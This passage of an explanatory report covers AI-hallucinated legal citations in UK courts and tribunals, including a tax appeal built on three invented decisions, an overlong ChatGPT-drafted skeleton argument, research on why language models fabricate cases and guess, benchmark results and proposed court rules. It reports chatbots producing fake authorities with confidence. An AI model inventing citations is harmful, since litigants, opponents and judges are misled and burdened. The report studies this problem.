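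HMRC appealed to the Upper Tribunal, arguing that the scheme's rules contain no test of honest belief. Judges Rupert Jones and Vimal Tilakapala agreed. They had some sympathy for the developer, who represented himself, but ruled that his beliefs were irrelevant "however honestly held". He had to repay both grants with interest, but HMRC did not seek a penalty.

### Three convenient decisions

The developer's skeleton argument, a written outline of his case, was due a week before the hearing on 21 May 2025. He missed the deadline, and on 16 May the tribunal emailed him a plain-language explanation of what it might contain. He filed one on 20 May, citing three First-tier Tribunal decisions, *Patel v HMRC*, *Ali v HMRC* and *Kamran v HMRC*, each with a neutral citation and a short summary of the result.

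Each of the three invented decisions supported his case. In *Patel*, the tribunal had supposedly taken a claimant's reasonable belief into account. *Ali* was about relying on an accountant's advice, and *Kamran* was about a claimant whose work had carried on as before. *Joshua Taylor v HMRC*, the genuine decision that Jones and Tilakapala later endorsed, went against him. In that case, a fitness coach could not claim because he had moved his business into a company. If nobody had questioned the invented decisions, *Taylor* would have looked like one side of a disagreement among First-tier judges.

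Even genuine decisions of that kind would have had limited value, because First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind the Upper Tribunal. *Ali* did not fit his facts very well either. He told the judges at the hearing that his accountants had only referred him to HMRC's guidance.

HMRC searched public and internal databases, found that the decisions did not exist and challenged him. Later the same day he filed a new version without the four paragraphs that relied on them. At the hearing he accepted that he had used online AI software to help with his written submissions. The judges did not name the program or expressly find that it had made up the decisions, although they assumed in their comments that it had.

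HMRC was unusually well placed to catch the invented cases because it would have been a party to all three and could search its own records as well as public ones. A car dealer or a former employer would have only the public databases, and failing to find a case there is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. In the Kirkcaldy rent case, even the tribunal's answer about its own decisions was partly wrong.

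The judges knew that the outcome had depended on HMRC's diligence. They noted that in other cases the opponent and the tribunal might both be unable to discover the error, or a hearing might have to be postponed while someone investigated. The developer's document arrived the day before the hearing, which left very little time to discover or investigate an error.

### Responsible, but not very culpable

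Jones and Tilakapala dealt with the false decisions in a postscript after deciding the appeal, so their remarks are obiter. They wrote that unrepresented parties, "just as legal representatives", remain responsible for the accuracy of what they present to a tribunal. This responsibility covers evidence as well as legal argument. They also warned against relying on AI without checking its output, particularly for statements about the law.

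They then declined to treat the developer as "highly culpable" and imposed no sanction. He had no legal training and did not owe the duties of a regulated lawyer. He might not have understood that the material was fictitious rather than just unreliable. He was also short of time because of his other responsibilities, and was doing his best to help the tribunal.

The Upper Tribunal therefore treated responsibility and blame as separate questions. A party responsible for a false citation has to correct the document and accept losing the point. Their blame depends on what they knew and could reasonably have done, and it affects whether a sanction is appropriate. The developer's honesty counted in his favour on the question of blame, though it did not help him keep the grants.

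The developer's time pressure was a poor reason for the judges to be lenient, since he had already missed the deadline and received a reminder. His possible ignorance that AI makes up cases is a much better reason, though it will become harder to believe as warnings spread. The judges did not list his quick withdrawal of the citations among their reasons, but it seems at least as important as his other commitments, because HMRC did not have to spend the hearing arguing about whether the decisions existed.

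The postscript quotes official guidance for judges, updated in April 2025, on what to do when a litigant seems to have used a chatbot. Judges should ask about it, find out what checks the litigant has made and explain that the litigant is responsible for the document. The guidance also recognises that a chatbot may be a litigant's only source of advice and that litigants "rarely have the skills independently to verify" the legal information it provides.

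A free search for [2023] UKFTT 138 (TC), the reference the developer gave for *Patel*, would have been enough to make him suspicious. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for accuracy they cannot check.

The judges relied on *Ayinde* for the available sanctions and said the Upper Tribunal could also use many of them. The developer could not have learned from that judgment, because Sharp gave it about two weeks after his hearing.

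The postscript's view of lay people's duties is hard to reconcile with the Kirkcaldy ruling six months later. Jones and Tilakapala were lenient partly because lay people don't have a lawyer's duties, while Sheriff MacRitchie saw no reason to exempt lay people from the duty to check. The difference may matter less in practice, because all three accepted that the party was responsible for the text and none of them punished anyone. But it would matter to a careless litigant who refused to withdraw a false case.

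A later tax appeal suggests that tribunals at least consider contempt. A former restaurant director challenged penalties after HMRC demanded more than £51,200. He lost, but City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that he escaped a contempt charge for citing fake cases. Lee's collection of confirmed and suspected incidents has one entry from Scotland's separate tribunal for devolved taxes, *LMT Property Investors v Revenue Scotland*.

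### 300 pages in an employment appeal

In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* [2026] EAT 139, a man used ChatGPT to produce a skeleton argument of 300 pages and about 132,000 words for the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law from employment tribunals. The judge was Marcus Pilgerstorfer KC. Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure*, a list of recent rulings, describes the case as an appeal against the striking out of a claim, which means a tribunal had ended it without a full hearing.

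The list places the ChatGPT document in the appeal, so it cannot have been the reason for the original strike-out. He was probably appealing against the Employment Tribunals' ruling in *Mr T Hancox v National Farmers Union & Others* (2021), although only his surname and the type of order link the two. In that case, a judge in Birmingham struck out all of a claimant's 2020 claims, partly because the claimant had conducted them in a "scandalous, unreasonable or vexatious" way. That ruling came before ChatGPT became available in late 2022.

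The older ruling is still relevant to AI because it shows that a tribunal can end a case over a party's conduct without finding that any authority was false. Filing an excessive amount of paperwork could in principle count as unreasonable conduct. But ending a case over one long document would be drastic, and a tribunal would normally want to give the party a chance to shorten it first.

Employment Cases Update gives only a one-line summary of *Hancox*, which mentions no false authorities and does not give the result or any ruling on the man's duty to check what ChatGPT had written. The length alone would have been a problem, because the judge and the other side's lawyer would each have to spend nearly nine hours reading 132,000 words at 250 words a minute. The argument in *Hancox* was about 27 times as long as the 11-page argument in *Bakshi*.

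At the Scottish rate of £22.10 for six minutes of a solicitor's time, nine hours would cost almost £2,000. That rate does not apply in an employment appeal, so the figure is only a rough guide. The opponent may also be unable to recover the money, because employment tribunals and the Employment Appeal Tribunal do not normally make the loser pay the winner's costs, though they can when a party has behaved unreasonably.

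A skeleton argument is supposed to save time by identifying the main points before the hearing. One that takes longer to read than the hearing lasts does not do this. Its author may not have read it, since ChatGPT can write a page much faster than a person can check one.

A tribunal that refused to look at such a document would save a lot of time but might miss a good point late in it. That risk is real for someone without a lawyer, who may not know which of forty arguments is the good one. Sending the document back with a page limit and a deadline is fairer. The party can still make every argument that matters, but has to select them, which the judge would otherwise have to do.

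### Length without falsehood

An employment judge made a gentler request in *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*. A party who wanted the tribunal to reconsider its decision on remedy (compensation and similar orders) had sent in four documents totalling 47 pages. The Law Gazette reports that they appeared to the judge to be written by AI, and that she found them "highly repetitive" and hard to understand in places. She said it was easier for a tribunal if people made their points in a single document and in their own words.

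Her complaint would have been just as valid if every statement in the 47 pages had been correct. There may have been errors too, because Lee's collection also includes *CX*. Asking for a person's own words also helps because a claimant has first-hand knowledge of what happened at work that a chatbot lacks, and a plain account of it is often more useful to an employment judge than pages of general law.

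But some people find it hard to write such an account. The Law Gazette reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, as Master of the Rolls (the senior civil judge in England and Wales), and the Lady Chief Justice have praised AI for helping litigants in person to formulate their claims. A person with poor English or little education may need that help to be understood at all. A rule that took "own words" literally would be hard on them, but a limit on length would not.

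It is uncertain how much of the pressure on employment tribunals comes from AI. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims rose by 39% in a year and that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March. The headline attributes the rise in claims to AI, but the judges warned only that AI was making submissions longer and more complex.

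The evidence for even that warning is thin. According to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), judges describe AI's part in making claims more complex as anecdotal. About 70,000 individual claims were open at the end of June 2026. With a backlog that long, whatever its cause, an extra day spent reading one party's documents delays someone else's hearing.

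### Why one remedy will not do for both

A judge can see that a document has 300 pages and send it back without reading it, but cannot spot an invented case by the document's length. The developer's invented decisions took up about 160 words of an otherwise ordinary skeleton argument, so no reasonable page limit would have kept them out.

Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports that Lord Justice Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls, has suggested a strict limit on how much litigants in person can write when outlining their case. He suggested it because judges are struggling with claims drafted by AI. The limit would have dealt with a document like the one in *Hancox* but would not have helped in *Patel*, *Ali* or *Kamran*.

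Requiring copies of the authorities, as the judges suggested in *Curran*, would have exposed the developer's three decisions, but it could make long submissions even harder to handle. A litigant with 300 pages of argument and a hundred genuine cases could comply, leaving the judge with thousands more pages to deal with.

Length also makes false citations harder to catch. Suppose a 300-page argument cites one case every three pages, and looking up each case takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours, on top of the nine hours of reading. An opponent with a modest budget would probably check only a few. The party who filed the document would need the same 17 hours to check it, so a duty to check every citation is also a good reason to write less. Someone who cites three cases in a short argument can check them all in half an hour.

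Paul Maddock and Shaun Johnson of the law firm DWF told the Law Gazette that AI-generated material can seem sophisticated and persuasive but be "fundamentally flawed". Unlike a rambling handwritten letter, a fluent document doesn't put the reader on guard or show which paragraphs need checking, so a careful opponent has to check all of them.

Courts do not object in principle to litigants in person using AI. Rose reported in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (November 2026) that a High Court judge had let litigants in person who won their case recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI subscription. Unlike ChatGPT, the tool was made for legal research, and its price would be hard to justify in a dispute over a few thousand pounds.

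## How often language models invent cases, and how often courts notice

The three invented decisions in the web developer's tax appeal looked genuine. A language model can easily produce citations like those because it learns what legal writing looks like much more easily than it learns which cases exist.

### Why an invented citation looks right

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. The model then writes by the same kind of prediction, adding a small piece of likely text at a time. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool.

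If a user asks for a Scottish decision on shared insurance costs and the model has written "[2024] SAC (Civ)", it will write a number next, because genuine citations have one there. It has learned the brackets, the abbreviation and a sensible range of numbers from real examples, but no pattern connects the number with the parties or the legal point. *Jennings* is number 41 of 2025 only because of when the court issued it. A model that hasn't learned that number can't work it out, but will still write one.

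*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that models hallucinate less about prominent cases. This is because lawyers and judges mention those cases in so many documents. A sheriff principal's ruling on a surveyors' bill may appear only on the court's website and in one news report, and a party litigant with a small claim is quite likely to need a ruling of that kind.

The question can make an invented case more likely, because people often ask a chatbot for a case that supports their argument when there may be no such case. People who write legal arguments rarely mention that they looked for an authority and found none, so a model trained on those arguments has had few examples of that answer to learn from. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that models also tend to accept false premises in legal questions.

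### The error rate as a formula

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some of these errors follow from pretraining, even if every statement in the training text is true. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Their proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The model sorts the pile by its own probabilities, accepting any statement that it rates as likelier than a fixed threshold. The main result is that a pretrained model writes false statements at least about twice as often as it sorts statements wrongly:

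**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are false. δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold of 1/|E|.

The last two terms are usually small. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is below 1%. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

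The factor of two arises because errors on the true and false halves of the pile both add to the model's false output. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements. It must give each a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the true statements. If its probabilities are accurate overall, about a tenth of its output is then statements below the threshold, and nearly all of those are false because there are so many more false statements than true ones. The model therefore sorts 10% of the pile wrongly, but at least about 20% of its output is false.

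Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of these facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum for the error rate, because it is a good estimate of how much is missing from that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

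A neutral citation is much like a birthday, except that the year and the court narrow the choice. The paper did not study legal citations, so its 20% figure does not estimate how often models invent cases. Its theorem also concerns models straight after pretraining. The paper argues that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to a popular claim, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

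### Why models guess

In the second stage, post-training, developers make the model more useful and try to stop it from making false statements. They judge their progress by standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for such an admission.

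They propose stating a required level of confidence in each question and deducting points for errors. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would improve the expected score only if the guess were more than 90% likely to be right. This scoring is much closer to what a litigant faces in court. A litigant who finds no authority only has to leave a sentence out of the argument, but one who cites an invented case may have to pay for the other side's search for it.

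Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how models behave when the right authority is missing. The test used 5,314 excerpts from American judgments, each with a blank where the judge had described what an earlier case decided. The model had to choose the missing description from five options or answer that none of them was right. In 1,670 of the excerpts, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case.

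Six text-generating models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of the altered excerpts. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88.2% on the original test, so it could usually find the right answer when there was one. Demir used mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and larger ones might do better. The most cautious system, a program that returns probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong description in 30% of the altered excerpts. It also declined to choose in 26% of the excerpts that did have a right answer.

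### What a search fixes

A chatbot with a search tool can query a database of judgments and write its answer from the documents it retrieves. If it links to a judgment, the user can open the link and check that the case exists. This largely solves the problem of invented cases, provided that the model uses the search tool.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions and checked whether each section of legislation the models cited existed. The 13 commercial models invented almost no sections when they had a search tool. Several small models that people can run on their own computers never used the tool, and some of these invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

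A model that can search may also guess when it finds nothing, because the usual tests still reward guessing. Nor does searching guarantee that the model will interpret what it finds correctly. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit whose database, CourtListener, holds more than 18 million citations. The tool shows only whether a case exists. Checking whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service.

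*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that the hallucination rate a checking program reports depends on how many real cases its database covers. A program with an incomplete database would treat missing real cases as invented, the same mistake the tribunal made when it told the Kirkcaldy sheriff's clerk that a real decision did not exist.

In an article for the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, Lee worries that judges who quote invented cases in full will help to spread them, since AI systems may pick up the names and principles from the judgment. An Australian judge has started to redact false citations for this reason, but British judges do not seem to have done the same. The Upper Tribunal's ruling on the tax appeal, for example, names all three invented decisions, so a careless web search for *Patel v HMRC* could find the name in a genuine judgment.

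### English answers to Scottish questions

To answer a legal question, a chatbot has to infer which country's law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that this inference depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. Language doesn't help a chatbot tell Scotland from England. A mention of a sheriff or a property factor is a clue that the question is Scottish, but a question about a landlord or a faulty car may contain no clue.

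England and Wales have more than ten times as many people as Scotland, and the gap in legal text is presumably similar. A language model is therefore more likely to apply English law when a question doesn't make the jurisdiction clear. It might give the small claims limit as £10,000, the usual figure in England, when the limit for Scotland's simple procedure is £5,000. It might also cite a real English judgment as if it bound a sheriff.

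There seems to be no published test of how well chatbots handle Scots law, though naming Scotland in the question ought to help. *Place Matters* (2025) compared hallucination rates for legal questions set in London, Los Angeles and Sydney. Its London results are a poor guide to Edinburgh, because a model that always assumed English law would do well on questions about London and badly on questions about Edinburgh.

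### Tests of chatbots

Demir cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. That figure includes false statements about real cases, and the models tested are long out of date.

The most relevant test for party litigants is by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, up to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations of American cases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name.

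The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%, a difference unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so there are more to check.

GPT-3.5 had by far the worst rate, even though it mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. GPT-4o cited much less famous cases and did better, so the rarity of cases cannot fully explain these results. Liu and colleagues based their requests on documents in which courts had found hallucinations, so ordinary questions might produce fewer.

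GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better. In the Thai test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues also made the models answer from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The worst model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53% of its sections. The risk of an invented citation therefore depends heavily on the model, and a litigant using a free service may not know which model they are using.

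These near-zero rates are for legislation and may not hold for case law. A country's main statutes are limited in number, and lawyers cite the same sections repeatedly. There are far more judgments, and most are rarely cited. Citing real law also doesn't make an answer good. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 still scored only 7.40 out of 10 under the marking scheme of Thailand's bar examiners.

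*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 models. Of the citations, 1.6% referred to law that did not exist, while 45.2% referred to real law that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 was right 90.3% of the time, and the weakest model was right 23.1% of the time.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) is a harder test for case law, in which models must supply American authorities without any search. On the tasks that depended most on recalling cases, 20 of 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. "Misleading" includes real cases that were the wrong ones, so this isn't a rate of invention. The result suggests that asking a chatbot to find a precedent from memory is a bad idea, even if every case it names exists.

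### Tests of legal research tools

Lawyers can pay for AI tools connected to databases of judgments. The best-known test of these tools, by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Companies had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues counted wrong answers and real sources that did not support the claim, as well as false citations. The figure is often misread as the share of responses with false citations, as in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*.

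There seems to be no 2026 test of the same commercial products. The closest is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested general models with similar tools. It put 413 research questions written by practising American lawyers to 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and CourtListener and read what they found.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly with these tools and 8.7% without them. To count as fully correct, an answer had to meet every criterion, about nine on average, and every link to a source had to work and lead to the right authority. With partial credit, the same model scored 85.4%. A lawyer could make good use of an answer that is 85% right, but a party litigant may not be able to tell which part is missing.

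In 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every legal criterion but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. Far more often, the model left out a necessary rule or case. Across all models, 20.4% of attempts were fully correct on questions with several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% on the rest.

As models improve, courts may therefore see fewer invented cases and more real ones that don't apply. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. A judge would find it much harder to recognise those errors as the work of AI than to recognise an invented case.

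For now, research tools seem to cause fewer of the recorded incidents than chatbots do. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people caught with hallucinations in their documents had most often used chatbots. That may be partly because far more people use chatbots.

### From one citation to a whole document

Even a low error rate per citation can put an invented case in many documents. If a chatbot invented 2% of the cases it cited, and each citation were independent of the others, the chance that all 20 citations in a document were genuine would be 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. The document would therefore have about a 33% chance of containing at least one invented case.

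The same calculation with two of the rates that Liu and colleagues measured gives these results:

| Share of citations invented | At least one in 3 citations | At least one in 20 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 4% | 22% | 71% |
| 2% (hypothetical) | 6% | 33% | 87% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 18% | 74% | 99.9% |

One invented citation makes others in the same document more likely, because a model that knows little about a subject will probably invent several cases, as seems to have happened in the tax appeal. If 2% of citations are invented, documents with 20 citations contain an average of 0.4 invented cases each. If invented cases always came in threes, only about 13% of those documents would contain any, so fewer people would have a problem, but it would be more serious.

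### The recorded cases

When Lee began writing about invented cases in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the UK and expected better technology to end the problem soon. In his *Counsel* article, from around the end of that year, he reported at least 31. His collection of cases had reached 76 in early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 on 28 October.

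Lee adds a case when he has written about it, so those 24 additions in eight weeks do not mean that 24 people cited invented cases in September and October. *Bakshi*, one of the last 13 additions, was added three months after the ruling.

Besides the 64 entries for people without lawyers, the collection has 18 for lawyers and their firms and 18 that are mixed or unclear. Few entries are Scottish. Two come from the Sheriff Appeal Court, one from a sheriff court and one from the Scottish tax tribunal. Some of the 24 Employment Tribunal entries are also Scottish, but Lee does not give the number in his breakdown. Scotland has about 8% of the UK's population, so a few more than four entries would not be surprisingly low.

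Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main worldwide collection of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported a total of 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

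Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. That is a larger share than in Lee's collection. This may be partly because Charlotin has especially good coverage of the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

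He may be right about the models, and the Thai results fit his explanation. But the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Demir counted 2,203 matters in the database in autumn 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. The other 939 were from earlier years, over 200 more than the whole database held when Bloomberg Government reported on it. If late discoveries continue on that scale, they could easily erase the fall of 86 cases between the first and third quarters.

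Charlotin collects more than invented cases. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

### What the counts leave out

Neither collection can show how often AI-assisted documents contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many people use AI for court documents without error. Lee's collection, for instance, has 24 Employment Tribunal entries over almost two years, against a backlog of about 70,000 claims. If a tenth of those claimants had used a chatbot, the 24 entries would represent a tiny fraction of the users. But the tribunals don't ask claimants whether they used AI, and most of the errors may have gone unnoticed.

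A false citation enters a collection only if someone looks it up, the judge mentions it in a decision, the court publishes the decision and the collector finds it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 documents each cite an invented case. If someone checks half of them, judges mention half of the problems found and courts publish a tenth of those decisions, 25 of the documents will appear in published decisions.

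Invented cases in small Scottish claims are likely to go unnoticed or unreported. The opponent may have no lawyer to check the citations, and a sheriff who decides a £1,000 dispute usually has no reason to publish a judgment. The Kirkcaldy rent case became public only because the sheriff agreed to write down his reasons.

Even a judge who suspects hallucinations may not check for them. Charlotin lists a Kansas case in which the court warned a man without a lawyer but did not establish whether his document contained hallucinations. Charlotin's own checking program found at least two.

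AI systems could help courts notice more errors, but they also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real American court documents and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so a clerk using it would spend much of their time checking genuine citations.

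The collections also contain cases that may not belong. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and one judgment can produce more than one entry. Charlotin normally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, but he makes exceptions where AI use was only alleged. People also made up citations before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues mention one in a Puerto Rico case from 2009, and their checking program found mistakes in documents written before language models were in common use.

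Totals can vary greatly depending on how a researcher defines the problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's collection grew by nearly 70 entries over roughly the same period, many of them from tribunals. The Bureau's cases include one unrelated to invented case law, in which a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

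## Proposed rules for AI-written court documents and their effect on people without lawyers

As of December 2026, Scotland seems to have no court rule or practice note (a court's published instructions on procedure) on AI for party litigants, although solicitors, advocates and court staff have guidance. England and Wales has guidance for judges and detailed proposals for lawyers, but its civil courts are still considering guidance for litigants in person, who account for most of the British incidents in Lee's collection.

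### What Scotland has

The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Our Approach to the Development of Services Using Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) applies only to the service's own staff and contractors, and does not tell party litigants whether to check citations. Its seven principles include testing AI systems for hallucinations, telling the public when AI is in use and naming a person responsible for each system. At the time, the service was not using AI in court decisions or considering it.

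The Law Society of Scotland's *Guide to Generative AI* is more useful, although the society wrote it for solicitors. Its announcement, *New guide navigates AI challenges for Scottish solicitors* (2024), says the guide will help solicitors avoid risks to their businesses and clients. The society warns that AI systems have made up case citations, and compares relying on AI for legal advice to relying on an unqualified member of staff. It also points out that asking a chatbot whether its answer applies in Scotland is not a reliable check, because the second answer may be as unreliable as the first. Lay people are even more likely than solicitors to make this mistake.

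The society proposes that someone legally qualified check AI output. Party litigants who use a chatbot usually do so because they have no such person to ask.

In his June 2026 speech to Glasgow lawyers, Pentland listed the existing guidance on AI, including guidance from the Faculty of Advocates, the UK and Scottish governments and the English judiciary. The list contains no Scottish practice note or court rule, and no guidance from the Scottish judiciary for its own judges. It may be incomplete, but Pentland heads the Scottish judiciary and would probably have mentioned a rule if there were one.

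Each sheriff therefore decides what to ask. In MFMac's *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026), a lawyer describes a recent hearing at which the sheriff invited both sides to say whether they had used AI in their written submissions, but expressed no view on whether they should have. Professionals know how to answer such a question, but a party litigant might well hear it as an accusation. In England, the Bar Standards Board requires barristers to be open about AI use when a court asks.

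A new Scottish rule would normally begin with the Scottish Civil Justice Council, which drafts rules for the civil courts. According to its *SCJC Consultations*, the council thought its 2022 changes to the Inner House rules were too technical for a full public consultation, so it sought comments from groups representing judges, practitioners and court officials instead. If the council consulted on AI in the same way, it would not hear from people without lawyers, who have the most to lose from a badly designed rule.

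### What England and Wales has, and what is coming

Judges in England and Wales have had guidance on AI since December 2023. The New Law Journal's *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (2025) covers the April 2025 version, which the Upper Tribunal quoted in the web developer's tax appeal. Whitelaw's *Guidance for lawyers seeking Intelligent and not Artificial results* explains that a newer version replaced it in October 2025. The April version relied on judges to tell chatbot users that they are responsible for what they file, but litigants who first hear this from the judge have already filed the document.

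The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on AI in court documents. The group's terms of reference, published on the page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, cover only legal representatives. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), described the aim as balancing improved access to justice through technology with maintaining confidence in the rule of law. It proposed that uses such as transcription and spell checking would not need to be declared.

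The group's chair, Lord Justice Birss, had once considered something much broader. According to the New Law Journal's *AI hallucinations land lawyers in hot water*, he suggested that lawyers might have to certify their pleadings as free of AI content or as verified. The final report of October 2026 is narrower. The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* counts 15 recommendations, and these are the main ones:

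| Who | What the working group recommended |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | No general duty to declare AI use in pleadings or written arguments, or to name the tools used |
| Witnesses of fact | A declaration that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statement |
| Expert witnesses | A declaration if AI has generated or influenced the substance of their report, with enough detail for others to test it |
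| Litigants in person | Urgent consideration of guidance |

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the English civil courts, would put the new requirements into a practice direction. Litigants in person were outside the working group's terms of reference, but people who answered the consultation asked for guidance anyway, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

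The group had a good reason for exempting lawyers. A lawyer takes professional responsibility for a document, so the court knows whom to blame for a false citation and doesn't need to know what software produced the document. This reasoning doesn't apply to litigants in person, who have no regulator. Exempting them as well would need a different argument, such as the difficulty of policing a declaration or its effect on people who answer honestly.

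The rule for witnesses might also affect litigants in person indirectly, because they are often the main witness in their own case. The rule is meant to keep evidence in the witness's own words, so a person who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a statement could easily break it without inventing anything. The rule committee will have to decide whether help with grammar counts as influencing the substance, which will matter most to people who write poorly.

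The Law Society of England and Wales broadly supports more transparency. However, *Law Society Says AI Court Guidance Lags Behind Rising Use* (Sareen, 2026) reports the Society's warning that disclosure rules are not enough without guidance and training. Law firms can train their staff, but someone who goes to court once, without a lawyer, will learn about AI from whatever information the court gives them.

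### The case for letting people use it

Senior judges have given some of the strongest support for party litigants' use of AI. Pentland told his audience that safe and responsible use "ought to be encouraged" where it promotes access to justice, effective participation and equality of arms (a fair chance for each side to present its case). He based this on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair hearing. On this view, a court would need a good reason to make AI too risky for people without lawyers to use, since AI might be the only help they have.

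Birss made the practical case in September 2026, a month before he became Master of the Rolls. Rose reports that he thinks a lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that many people who use chatbots would never see a lawyer, so the fair comparison is with what they could have written alone. He said that litigants in person now often explain their case more clearly and make more relevant points.

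That is one judge's impression, and Rose points to the 300-page argument in *Hancox* as a counter-example. The impression still deserves to be taken seriously, because the collections of invented cases leave out the people whom AI helped, and news reports don't cover a party litigant who files two clear pages with a genuine authority.

Strict rules would also burden people without lawyers more than their opponents. A company's solicitor already has legal databases and can add a check to an existing routine. A party litigant has to learn what a neutral citation is, probably in their spare time. If the penalty for a mistake is frightening enough, some people will drop good claims and others will keep using chatbots but hide it.

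There seems to be little good evidence on whether AI improves results for people without lawyers. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that the justice system measures how efficiently AI works but not whether it helps people deal with legal problems.

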